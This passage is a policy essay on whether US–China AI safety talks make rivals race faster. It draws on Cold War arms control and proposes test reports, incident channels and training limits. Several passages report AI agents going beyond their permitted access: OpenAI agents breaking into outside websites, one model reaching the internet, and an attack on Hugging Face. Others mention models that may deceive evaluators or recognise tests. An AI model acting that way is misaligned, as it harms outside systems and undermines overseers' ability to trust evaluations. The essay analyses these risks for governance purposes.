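A weak shield can be even more dangerous in a crisis. Suppose a country's shield can stop only 20 missiles and its rival has 100. The shield is nearly useless against an attack by all 100, but if its owner strikes first and destroys 80 on the ground, it can stop the 20 that remain. Although the shield itself can't hurt anyone, it gives both sides a reason to strike first.

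Soviet officials were slow to accept the case against missile defences. When President Lyndon Johnson and McNamara raised the subject at Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, defended such systems as a way to save lives. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty. Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists who had taken part in the meetings took the case against defences to their own government and helped persuade it.

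The scientists' arguments helped bring about the ABM Treaty, but they can't explain it alone. The Soviet system around Moscow could not have stopped a large attack, the United States was starting to build defences of its own, and both systems were expensive. MIRVs made any shield easier to overwhelm. The historian John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), warns against treating such treaties as pure cooperation, because states often use arms talks to gain an advantage. In his account, some supporters of the ABM Treaty wanted disarmament, some wanted a stable balance and others wanted the United States to come out ahead.

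Even a modest contribution counts against the claim that dialogue lowers perceived risk. Here talks raised officials' estimate of the danger in one technology, and the two governments held that technology back. The argument was also more than an assurance, because a Soviet physicist could check it on paper without trusting the Americans who offered it. Rival AI researchers could exchange this kind of argument too, for example by explaining how a training method produces deceptive systems in enough detail for the other side to reproduce the result.

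But persuasion took about eight years and applied only to defences, while both sides kept multiplying their warheads, as the SALT figures show. AI developers change their systems much faster than the superpowers changed their missiles, so an argument that takes eight years to reach the people in charge would probably come too late.

### The missile gap

Silence between rivals can also speed up a race. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence expected the Soviets to have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Politicians began to talk about a "missile gap", and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles. By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, American analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers,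 though the true number was apparently about four.

Schelling and Morton Halperin, another early theorist of arms control, explained why such mistakes tend to be overestimates. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) quotes their view that a country has strong reasons to guess high when it knows its information about a rival is poor. Planners who overestimate the enemy waste money, but they may lose a war if they underestimate it. If both sides guess high and build to match, each side's buildup makes the other's guess more accurate.

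The West kept exaggerating the Soviet threat well after the missile gap. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* quotes the journalist Strobe Talbott, who concluded that Western policy had rested for more than four decades on "a grotesque exaggeration" of Soviet power. Exaggerating a rival's power is the opposite of being lulled, and in the late 1950s it led the United States to order missiles against a threat that barely existed.

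Satellites, not talks, corrected the figure, and the build-up continued anyway. Kennedy's government knew by late 1961 that the gap was in America's favour, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false estimate had helped to create programmes, budgets and campaign promises that continued after it was corrected. Better information about a rival is probably most useful before a government has committed itself.

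*To Arms Control or Not* also describes the opposite mistake. A country that wrongly thinks it has good information may become complacent and underestimate its rival. The effect of an information exchange therefore depends on how well each side understands the exchange's limits. If Chinese and American officials know that they have seen only a small part of each other's AI work, they will probably keep overestimating it. If a friendly visit to one laboratory convinces them that they have seen everything, they may underestimate it, and a side that underestimates its rival is likely to slow down.

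### Too little or too much

The Cold War critics and the critics of AI dialogue both fear false comfort, but they expect it to lead to opposite behaviour.

| | Lulling effect | Argument against AI dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| What people wrongly stop fearing | The rival | The technology |
| What they do as a result | Too little arming | Too much development |
| Who does it | The more trusting side | Both sides |
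| Who is in danger | The more trusting side | Both sides |

The evidence against lulling therefore doesn't refute the argument about AI. A country that was not lulled kept testing and adding warheads, which Perle would have found encouraging. The AI equivalent would be two countries that sign a safety agreement and then build more capable systems at least as fast as before, an outcome that someone worried about AI would want to avoid.

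The Cold War evidence doesn't support the argument that AI safety dialogue speeds up the race by falsely reassuring rivals, because false comfort rarely seems to have caused the build-ups. The American underground test programme and MIRVs began before the agreements that people blame for them. When an agreement did add pressure to build, it was usually because of promises made to generals, senators and allies who felt less safe under it. An American president could make a similar promise today, offering hawks faster AI development in return for supporting a safety agreement with China. This could happen without anyone believing that AI had become safer, so correcting false beliefs wouldn't help.

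The remedies for lulling and for racing also conflict. An official who fears being lulled by a rival will ask for more effort, as the Joint Chiefs did in 1963. In an AI race, more effort on capability is what endangers both sides. More effort on monitoring, the Chiefs' fourth safeguard, doesn't have this drawback.

Fear of the rival and fear of the technology were also harder to separate in the Cold War than they are with AI. A nuclear missile was dangerous mainly because an enemy might fire it, so an American who worried less about Moscow also worried less about missiles. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe even if its developer meant no harm. Fallout was one of the few nuclear dangers that didn't depend on hostile intent, since it came from a country's own tests as well as its enemy's. It is also the only case where an agreement calmed the public while the governments continued their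 weapons work.

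## Has AI safety dialogue so far been followed by faster racing?

Rival governments and companies have held talks about AI safety since late 2023, and AI systems have improved quickly the whole time. The table below lists the main events.

| Date | Event | What the participants agreed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | 28 countries, including China and the United States, acknowledged that the most capable AI could do catastrophic harm |
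| May 2024 | Seoul summit | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they couldn't keep below set limits |
| May 2024 | US–China talks in Geneva | No significant results |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | A broad statement that the United States and Britain did not sign |
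| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | To start an official dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | To continue the dialogue and set up an incident channel |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Six American companies promised internal controls and outside audits |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | More cooperation on AI, with few details |

China and the United States made slow progress. Sullivan recalls that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, and that Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that after Geneva, the two governments went more than two years without another official conversation on AI. Larger meetings continued. In summer 2026, the G7 leaders met AI executives in France,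 and the United Nations invited all 193 member states to a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

In May 2026 Beijing confirmed that China and the US would hold a formal dialogue on AI. Both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) describes the planned meeting as the first official one in Trump's second term devoted only to AI.

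The dialogue took place during a round of trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that the National Security Council and the State Department led the earlier official talks for the United States, and that China seemed to treat those talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship. The choice of trade negotiators suggests that both governments now wanted calmer relations at least as much as safer technology. If so, any reassurance was probably more about the rival than about AI.

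Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue in Washington later that month. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round in November and set up an incident channel. The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint.

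On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Gan pointed out that it also leaves each company free to choose its own speed.

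### What did the Shenzhen meeting produce?

Bessent described American hopes for the next round in a speech on 10 November, which the Treasury published. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

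On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. The same day, reporters in Beijing asked the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, about an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains, and she answered that nobody should form closed and exclusive groups (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Xiao had advised both governments in September to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

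Trump and Xi met three days later. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting, as summarised in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, also included a pledge to cooperate more on AI.

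American officials described more specific results. In an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that use AI. Later in the interview he spoke of "major" military operations, which would be a far narrower promise. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" on the same day without explaining what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

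The official AI exchange was separate from the leaders' meeting. Five days after that meeting, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as due in November. The two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Anything agreed there is too recent to have changed how fast anyone develops AI. The leaders' meeting led to promises and a principle about military use, but the public accounts mention no shared evaluation and no working rules for the incident channel.

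### Did anyone sound reassured?

In public, American officials gave competition as their reason for speed. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump mentioned joint safeguards and said "Whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins" at the same press conference. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump had called for caution in his speech at the Shenzhen summit but rejected "globalist" regulation. Neither man said that talking to China had made it safe to speed up.

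Trump came closest to reassurance when he told Xi that while the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). He was talking about the countries' relationship, not the safety of AI systems. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist interviewed by Global Times, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly and keep its technological advantage. A government with that plan would race while it talked, even if the talks had not misled it about anything.

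Public statements are weak evidence, though, because an executive who relaxed after a summit would have little reason to announce it and might not have noticed the change.

If anything, Trump sounded more worried after the dialogue began. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November he said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". In between, he had replaced the White House's cyber director, and technology outages in the United States had become more frequent. The outages could easily explain the change in tone.

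Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). By contrast, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump felt free to approve the discussions because he was confident that America was ahead. Each side may have seen the talks as a sign that it was winning. That could encourage a developer to press on, whether or not it believed that AI was safe.

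Americans' concern about AI hardly changed after the early summits. In Pew Research Center surveys, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The figure was 51% a year later and 50% in June 2025. The two-point fall is small enough to be chance, and most of the people surveyed probably never heard about the summits.

The White House accord is a better test of whether dialogue calms outsiders. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduced demand for regulation most when a whole industry joined, and the accord included most leading American developers. At the time of the November vote, people in both parties opposed unrestricted growth in data centres, so voters had not obviously relaxed. But many objected to noise and pollution, so their opposition is weak evidence of how much they feared a catastrophe.

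### Did development speed up?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Epoch estimates that this is about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year.

Epoch notes that the change, which came five months after Bletchley, roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. Developers had a strong reason to use those techniques whatever governments said at Bletchley, because they worked, so the timing alone doesn't show that dialogue sped up the race. The governments had also signed a warning, which was unlikely to reassure rivals.

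After that, the index rose fairly steadily, by 14 to 16 points a year depending on the dates and models compared. There was no evident jump after Seoul, the Biden–Xi statement or Paris. The latest large gain came with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026. It was developed before the American and Chinese negotiators held their first dialogue on AI, so its score can't reflect any effect of that dialogue.

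A small effect also wouldn't show up in the index. If a summit made developers 10% faster, the best score after a year would be only 1.5 points higher than otherwise, and a single new model can easily raise it by more. A speed-up of about 3%, like the one in the two-player race experiment, would add less than half a point a year. The steady trend makes it unlikely that any summit doubled the pace of AI development, but it doesn't rule out the modest changes that seem more plausible.

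Spending rose much more sharply than the index. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in computing infrastructure, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The companies gave those figures with their first-quarter results, before Trump went to Beijing in May, so the agreement to start a dialogue can't have caused the increase.

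Amazon and Alphabet raised their spending plans again in July, after the Beijing agreement, which is the order of events the argument against dialogue predicts. But both companies rent computing power to AI developers and could see demand growing, so they had good reason to build more data centres even if their directors were as worried about catastrophe as before. Each of the four companies could also fear losing customers to the other three, whether or not it felt safer.

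Government policy also became more competitive around the talks. The chip controls of 16 November were meant to hold China back, and Asia Times describes a consensus in China that such restrictions only push Chinese firms to become self-sufficient. If Chinese developers speed up in 2027, the controls will be at least as plausible an explanation as the dialogue.

### The missing comparison

Even if AI development clearly sped up after a summit, that would not show that the summit caused it, because the same events can lead governments to talk and developers to change speed. OpenAI paused training for 11 days in 2026 because one of its own models had reached the internet. The pause overlapped with Xi's visit to Washington, so someone who looked only at the dates might wrongly conclude that the summit had slowed AI down.

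A made-up example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose a historian has records of 20 six-month periods, 10 of which had an alarming AI accident. Governments held talks in eight of the periods with an accident and in two of the periods without one. In the periods without talks, developers paused in half of those with an accident and in none of the others.

| True effect of talks | Pauses in the 10 periods with talks | Pauses in the 10 periods without talks |
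|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| They halve the chance that an accident leads to a pause | 2 | 1 |

If talks have no effect, pauses are still four times as common in periods with talks, because accidents are more common in those periods. The second row assumes that talks do the kind of damage their critics fear. Even then, pauses are twice as common in periods with talks, so the historian would probably conclude that talks helped. To find the harm, the historian would have to compare the eight alarming periods that had talks with the two that didn't, and two periods are far too few to learn much from.

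The real record is harder to interpret than this. Between 2023 and 2026, AI became more capable and more profitable, accidents became more serious, and the rivalry between China and the United States deepened. Each of these changes could affect both the amount of dialogue and the pace of development. Chan's remark about Trump suggests another difficulty. If governments are more willing to talk when they feel ahead, they will hold talks when they are under less pressure to hurry, and the talks will look more calming than they are.

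Nobody can observe how the same three years would have gone without dialogue. The closest comparison is the gap in official US–China talks between May 2024 and September 2026. AI improved at its new, faster rate for almost all of that time, which shows that developers can race hard without regular talks between their governments. But some dialogue continued during the gap, including the discussions among scientists and other experts that Xiao mentions, the Biden–Xi statement and the Paris summit. The United States also changed presidents, so the gap differs from other periods in many ways besides the lack of official talks.

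### A survey timed to a summit

A better study would begin before a summit, which is possible because governments usually announce the date in advance. Trump and Xi, for example, were expected to meet again in Miami in December 2026. Researchers could recruit people in both countries who influence the pace of AI, such as officials, legislators' advisers, research managers and company directors. They would ask the same questions shortly before the meeting and again shortly after it:

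- How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe in the next ten years?
- How likely is the rival country to exploit a pause?
- How many weeks of safety testing should the next major model get before release?

The first two answers would distinguish fear of the technology from fear of the rival. The third is closer to a real decision, so it would show whether a change in belief affected choices.

Other events that week would still affect the answers collected before and after. To account for this, researchers could randomly choose half of the participants to read a summary of the agreement before the second survey and have the rest read it afterwards. Any difference between the two groups' answers should then come from the summary. This would work poorly for officials who already knew what was in the agreement from following the negotiations, but better for advisers and company directors who had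 seen only a headline. Those advisers and directors are also more likely to misunderstand what the agreement does.

The study could be fairly small. If people's estimates of the danger change between surveys for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 175 people in each half would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 3 points. That many advisers and managers exist, but only a few dozen people make the final decisions about the largest AI systems, and interviews and internal records would be more useful for studying them.

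Participants might worry less because the agreement really had made AI safer, so a fall in worry would not prove that the reassurance was false. Independent experts could read the full text and estimate how much it reduced the danger. If the experts estimated that the risk had fallen by 1 point and participants' worry had fallen by 3, the 2-point difference would be a rough measure of false reassurance. A year later, the researchers could check whether the participants whose worry fell most had approved shorter tests or faster releases.

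### What would happen without talks?

Defenders of dialogue think silence is more dangerous. Sullivan writes that it would be "deeply irresponsible" for the two countries to race ahead without discussing the risks. Xiao gives the example of an AI system that causes an unintended cyberattack. The country it hits may have little time to find out whether the attack was deliberate, and a government that distrusts its rival may assume it was and retaliate.

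OpenAI's agents recently broke into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, finds it unclear how the Chinese or American government would convince the other that it was not under attack if agents like these got into its sensitive infrastructure. The incident channel is meant to solve this problem. It could prevent a war even if it had no effect on how fast either country develops AI.

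Defenders of dialogue can also argue that its absence speeds up the race, since planners who know little about a rival tend to overestimate it, as Americans did during the missile gap. But an incident channel would correct such errors only slightly, because a government would learn from it what had gone wrong in a foreign laboratory, but not how advanced the laboratory was.

Sceptics doubt that the present talks matter enough to reassure anyone. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to all the relationship can support, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiated commitments. They note that the 2024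 Geneva talks stalled, and recommend delegations that combine senior officials with technical experts.

The two governments may not be ready for even that much. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither has institutions with both the ability to test AI models and authority over national security. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the incident channel would first require each country to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

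Officials who work on the channel know about these gaps, so its existence should not reassure them much. But a legislator who has only read that the two countries set up a hotline could easily assume it already works.

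## How can dialogue be designed so that it does not reassure falsely?

When the White House announced the incident channel in September 2026, it didn't say when the channel would open. It also didn't define which incidents would lead a government to use the channel, or what that government would have to share, as the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out. The White House could have listed these gaps in the announcement.

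Admitting gaps helps keep beliefs accurate, which breaks the second step of the argument against dialogue. A limit on development addresses the third step, because it can hold back even a developer that badly misjudges the danger. Other rules are meant for legislators and voters, who may put less pressure on developers when they hear good news.

### Reports that are hard to misread

A report on a shared evaluation can state what the testers left out, how dangerous a model that passes could still be, how independent the testers were, and when the result goes out of date. Testers often know most of this already, so publishing it takes little effort. Governments still withhold much of it. In June 2026 Trump set up voluntary cybersecurity reviews of advanced models before release, but his government had not published the criteria, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. A Chinese official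 who hears that a model passed such a review can't tell what criteria it met. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would be a good opportunity to agree on a common format for reports.

To show how independent the testers were, a report would have to state who chose the tasks, who paid, how many times the test ran and whether the developer could block publication. The testers' access matters too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with continuing access to training. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao compares this proposal with Chinese rules. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role while a model is in development. A Chinese framework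 asks developers to check safety during training and lists the possibility that models deceive evaluators as a risk, but it is only guidance.

An embedded evaluator sees failed runs as well as successful ones, so a developer would find it harder to publish only its best result. The evaluator could also detect hidden capabilities sooner, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. But someone who works beside a company's engineers for a year may come to share their blind spots. Companies could rotate evaluators, and reports could include how long each had worked there.

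Results also go out of date. In an earlier example, officials put the chance that a system was dangerous at 40%, and a pass lowered it to 15.6%. Suppose the developer then changes the system once a month, by training it further or connecting it to new tools. If each change has a 5% chance of making a safe system dangerous, and none makes a dangerous system safe, the chance of danger after *k* changes is

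1 − 0.844 × 0.95^*k*.

After six changes it is 38%, almost as high as before the test. An official who still quotes 15.6% is relying on a test done before those changes.

OpenAI already does something close to setting an expiry date. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do, or if new connections make it riskier. In the example, the pass would have lost nearly all its value by the time of a six-month review, so the requirement to revise after such changes matters more. These rules mainly concern models in public use, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers purely internal models only in some cases. A true expiry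 date would be stricter, because the result would lapse unless the developer ran the test again.

Even a complete report can mislead if two governments understand its words differently. Tsinghua CISS and Brookings have worked on this problem in unofficial talks. In February 2025 the participants proposed 20 terms about AI risk, and each side wrote its own definitions of nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks(Part I)* (2025). That November they used specific scenarios to compare what each side meant by "loss of control", as CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reports.

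Liu Chong also wants the two governments to agree on common terms. He works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI* summarises an article he published on 28 September 2026. Liu asks the two countries to define what level of autonomy is dangerous, when a model's behaviour becomes a security incident, and under what conditions training should slow or stop. He doesn't ask them to share core technology or adopt the same AI policy.

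### Bad news as well as good

Governments can leave out accidents just as developers can leave out failed tests, and a rival may take the silence as stronger evidence of safety than it is. Suppose a country's developers have a serious accident in 30% of months.

| Share of accidents the country reports | Chance that a month without a report had an accident |
|---|---|
| One in three | 22% |
| Two in three | 12.5% |
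| 95% | 2% |

Suppose a foreign official thinks there is a 30% chance that a country had an accident in a given month. If the country reports only one accident in three, a month without a report should lower that estimate to 22%. An official who assumes that the country reports every accident will lower it to zero.

How much a government can infer from a rival's silence also depends on which incidents the rival is expected to report. In interviews with VOA, Triolo suggested that governments would probably notify each other when an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Chan expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Neither threshold would clearly have covered the internal outage that OpenAI's agents caused in July 2026, a week before they attacked Hugging Face.

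Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that could deal with this problem. It would routinely share information about incidents, have a separate procedure for notifying the other side of an incident, and review incidents afterwards. Routine reports could include near misses that would not prompt a call to the other government. Xiao would start with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and a joint technical group that meets regularly.

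*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended that American officials open the official dialogue with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let the Chinese side ask questions. This would probably raise perceived risk, whereas the argument that dialogue speeds up the race assumes that dialogue lowers it. The briefing would also give Chinese experts something to check, as the case against missile defence did for Soviet scientists.

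### Limits that hold whatever people believe

An agreement can limit how many risky steps a developer may take before the next check. Such a limit can stop a leader who misreads accurate reports or wants to go faster despite them. In the opening example, rivals who underestimated the danger took about 20 steps and faced a total risk of 26%. If an agreement had held them to 12 steps, the total risk would have been 16.6%, however wrong they were about the danger.

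Under such an agreement, a pass would permit one defined step, such as a single training run with at most twice the computing power of the last. OpenAI's November 2026 statement sets a rule of this kind for the company itself, requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. But no outside body has to agree, so OpenAI could relax the rule under pressure from a competitor.

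The two countries also need to agree on how to respond to a failure. Liu thinks AI is developing too quickly for anyone to draw a fixed line between safe and unsafe. He suggests that the two countries track how the risks change and match each level of risk with a response.

Graded responses also help with false alarms. In the earlier example, 36 of every 100 systems fail the test, and six of those are safe. Developers would fight a rule that ended six harmless projects. A graded rule could instead pause work after a first failure until a second, independent test, and impose a long stop only if the system failed again. On average, 22.5 dangerous systems and 0.6 safe ones would then face the long stop. However, 7.5 dangerous systems that failed the first test would pass the second and continue.

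Limits can also increase risk. Once a pass permits a step, managers will treat the pass as clearance, which makes risk compensation more likely under Hedlund's conditions. If the rivals would have taken only 10 steps on their own, a limit of 12 that both treat as a target raises the total risk from 14.0% to 16.6%. The permitted step therefore has to be smaller than the one a confident developer would take anyway.

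Developers would also have more reason to game the test, so both sides would need to set it in advance and count every test run. A cap on computing power still lets developers get more capability out of each training run, much as SALT I allowed more warheads on each missile.

### Keeping outsiders alert

Legislators and voters rarely read more than a report's conclusion, so one remedy is to bar testers from concluding that a system is "safe". When the British government set up its AI institute in 2023, it did not intend the institute's evaluations to designate any system as safe.

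Somebody still has to decide whether a system may go ahead. The developer could argue for its system in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties to deployment in a given context. Testers could provide evidence for or against the system and a public authority could decide, so the testers would never have to endorse it.

Under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, a safety case for training should cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of model misbehavior. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. An authority that relies on one should therefore state which use it is approving and for how long.

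Publishing dissent shows outsiders that experts still disagree. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 illustrates the danger of keeping dissent private. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, argued that the weather was too cold to launch. Their managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. A presidential commission later found that the officials who made the final decision had not known that the engineers still objected. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, published his own harsher assessment of the shuttle's reliability as an appendix to its report.

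A joint evaluation could set aside space for testers to dissent. A tester who opposes cooperation might dissent from every passing result, so the rules should require technical reasons that others can check.

Leaders' announcements after a summit also matter. The Center for American Progress wanted Trump and Xi to issue a joint statement of concern about losing control of AI and to commit to talks about pacing. Such an announcement would probably calm voters less than one saying that tests had gone well.

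Laws already in force depend less on whether voters remain alarmed. Illinois, for example, will require developers of the most capable models to undergo independent audits from January 2028, even if a summit has just ended on friendly terms.

### A joint statement, rewritten

Suppose the two governments issue this statement in March 2027:

> Experts from both countries have jointly tested leading AI systems from China and the United States. The tests found no unacceptable risk.

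Both sentences could be true. But a reader can't tell which risks the experts looked for, who decided what was acceptable, or whether "leading" systems include the ones still in training. A version that follows the rules above might read:

> From 1 to 12 March 2027, testers from both countries gave two publicly available AI systems, one Chinese and one American, 300 different cyberattack tasks each. Neither system completed an attack, but a system that succeeds once in every 100 attempts would still have about a 5% chance of this result. Both teams used the same tasks, so their results are not independent, and the systems may have recognised that these were tests. We did not test for biological misuse or deception, we did not test systems still in training, and we have not judged whether either system is safe. The developers did not pay for the work and could not block this report. The result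 lapses on 30 June 2027, or earlier if a developer changes the system we tested. Until then, each developer may begin one training run with up to twice the computing power of its last. If a system completes an attack in a later test, its developer will halt that run until both teams have repeated the test, and its government will inform the other within 48 hours. The annex describes three serious incidents that the two developers have reported since January. It also explains why two of the 12 testers think the tasks were too easy to justify another training run.

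| Change | Steps it acts on | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the danger tested, the number of attempts and the omissions | 1 and 2 | Stops readers from extending the result to other dangers, and lets specialists work out how much risk remains |
| Says that both teams used the same tasks | 2 | Stops readers from counting one result twice |
| Sets a lapse date | 2 | Makes the developer repeat the test or lose the result |
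| Lists recent incidents | 1 and 2 | Puts bad news next to the good |
| Permits one training run and fixes the response to a failure | 3 and 4 | Limits the added speed even if readers are too confident |
| Prints the dissent and declines to say "safe" | 3, through outsiders | Gives legislators a reason to keep asking questions |

A newspaper could still shorten all this to "Chinese and American AI systems pass safety test". The governments would do better to write the short version themselves, such as "Two AI systems failed to complete cyberattacks in a limited test whose result expires in June." They could first test different wordings on a few hundred advisers, as Marteau and colleagues did with explanations of smear results.

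### What the measures would cost

The sentence about training runs is the most likely to stop the governments from agreeing on any statement. Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the current dialogue and incident channel include no enforcement or verification and would not restrain innovation in either country. MacCarthy and Schonander, who oppose negotiated commitments, also want to keep export controls and open-source policy off the agenda.

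Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports mutual exchange on incident reports and evaluation methods. But she says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. So a limit that depended on an American test would probably fail.

Verification may be harder still. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are too closely mixed for ordinary arms control, because inspectors would have to pry into military and economic secrets. A cap on computing power might need less intrusion. Inspectors would still need access to data centres, but they could measure how much computing power was used without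 seeing the model.

It is also unclear who would run such a scheme. Asia Society lists nine American bodies that could contribute, but finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions. Companies may take on this role. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, according to the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI also wants international standards that define high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Developers that write such standards could choose ones their own systems already meet.

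Whether to insist on limits and risk ending the talks depends on what talks without limits would do. In the opening example, the total risk without dialogue was 18.3%. Suppose that talks without limits would lead to 12 steps and a risk of 16.6%, while talks with a limit of 10 steps would bring the risk down to 14.0%. Insisting on the limit is then worthwhile unless the chance that it ends the talks is above about 60%, since

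0.6 × 18.3% + 0.4 × 14.0% ≈ 16.6%.

If talks without limits would instead lead to 15 steps and a risk of 20.3%, insisting on limits is right even if it is certain to end the talks. People who accept the argument against dialogue should therefore demand limits, while those who expect only mild compensation have more to lose by doing so. The calculation leaves out any war that an incident channel might prevent, which is a reason to keep the channel separate from the dispute over limits. It also leaves out what hawks might demand in return for accepting a limit, as the Joint Chiefs did in 1963.

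Incident reports can expose secrets, such as how a developer's network is built or which new attack its agents invented. Contact points could receive the details privately and publish a shorter account after the problem is fixed. American aviation solved a similar problem in 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential safety reports from pilots and removing names before sharing them. Removing names works well with thousands of pilots, but there are so few leading AI developers that everyone could guess whose report it was.

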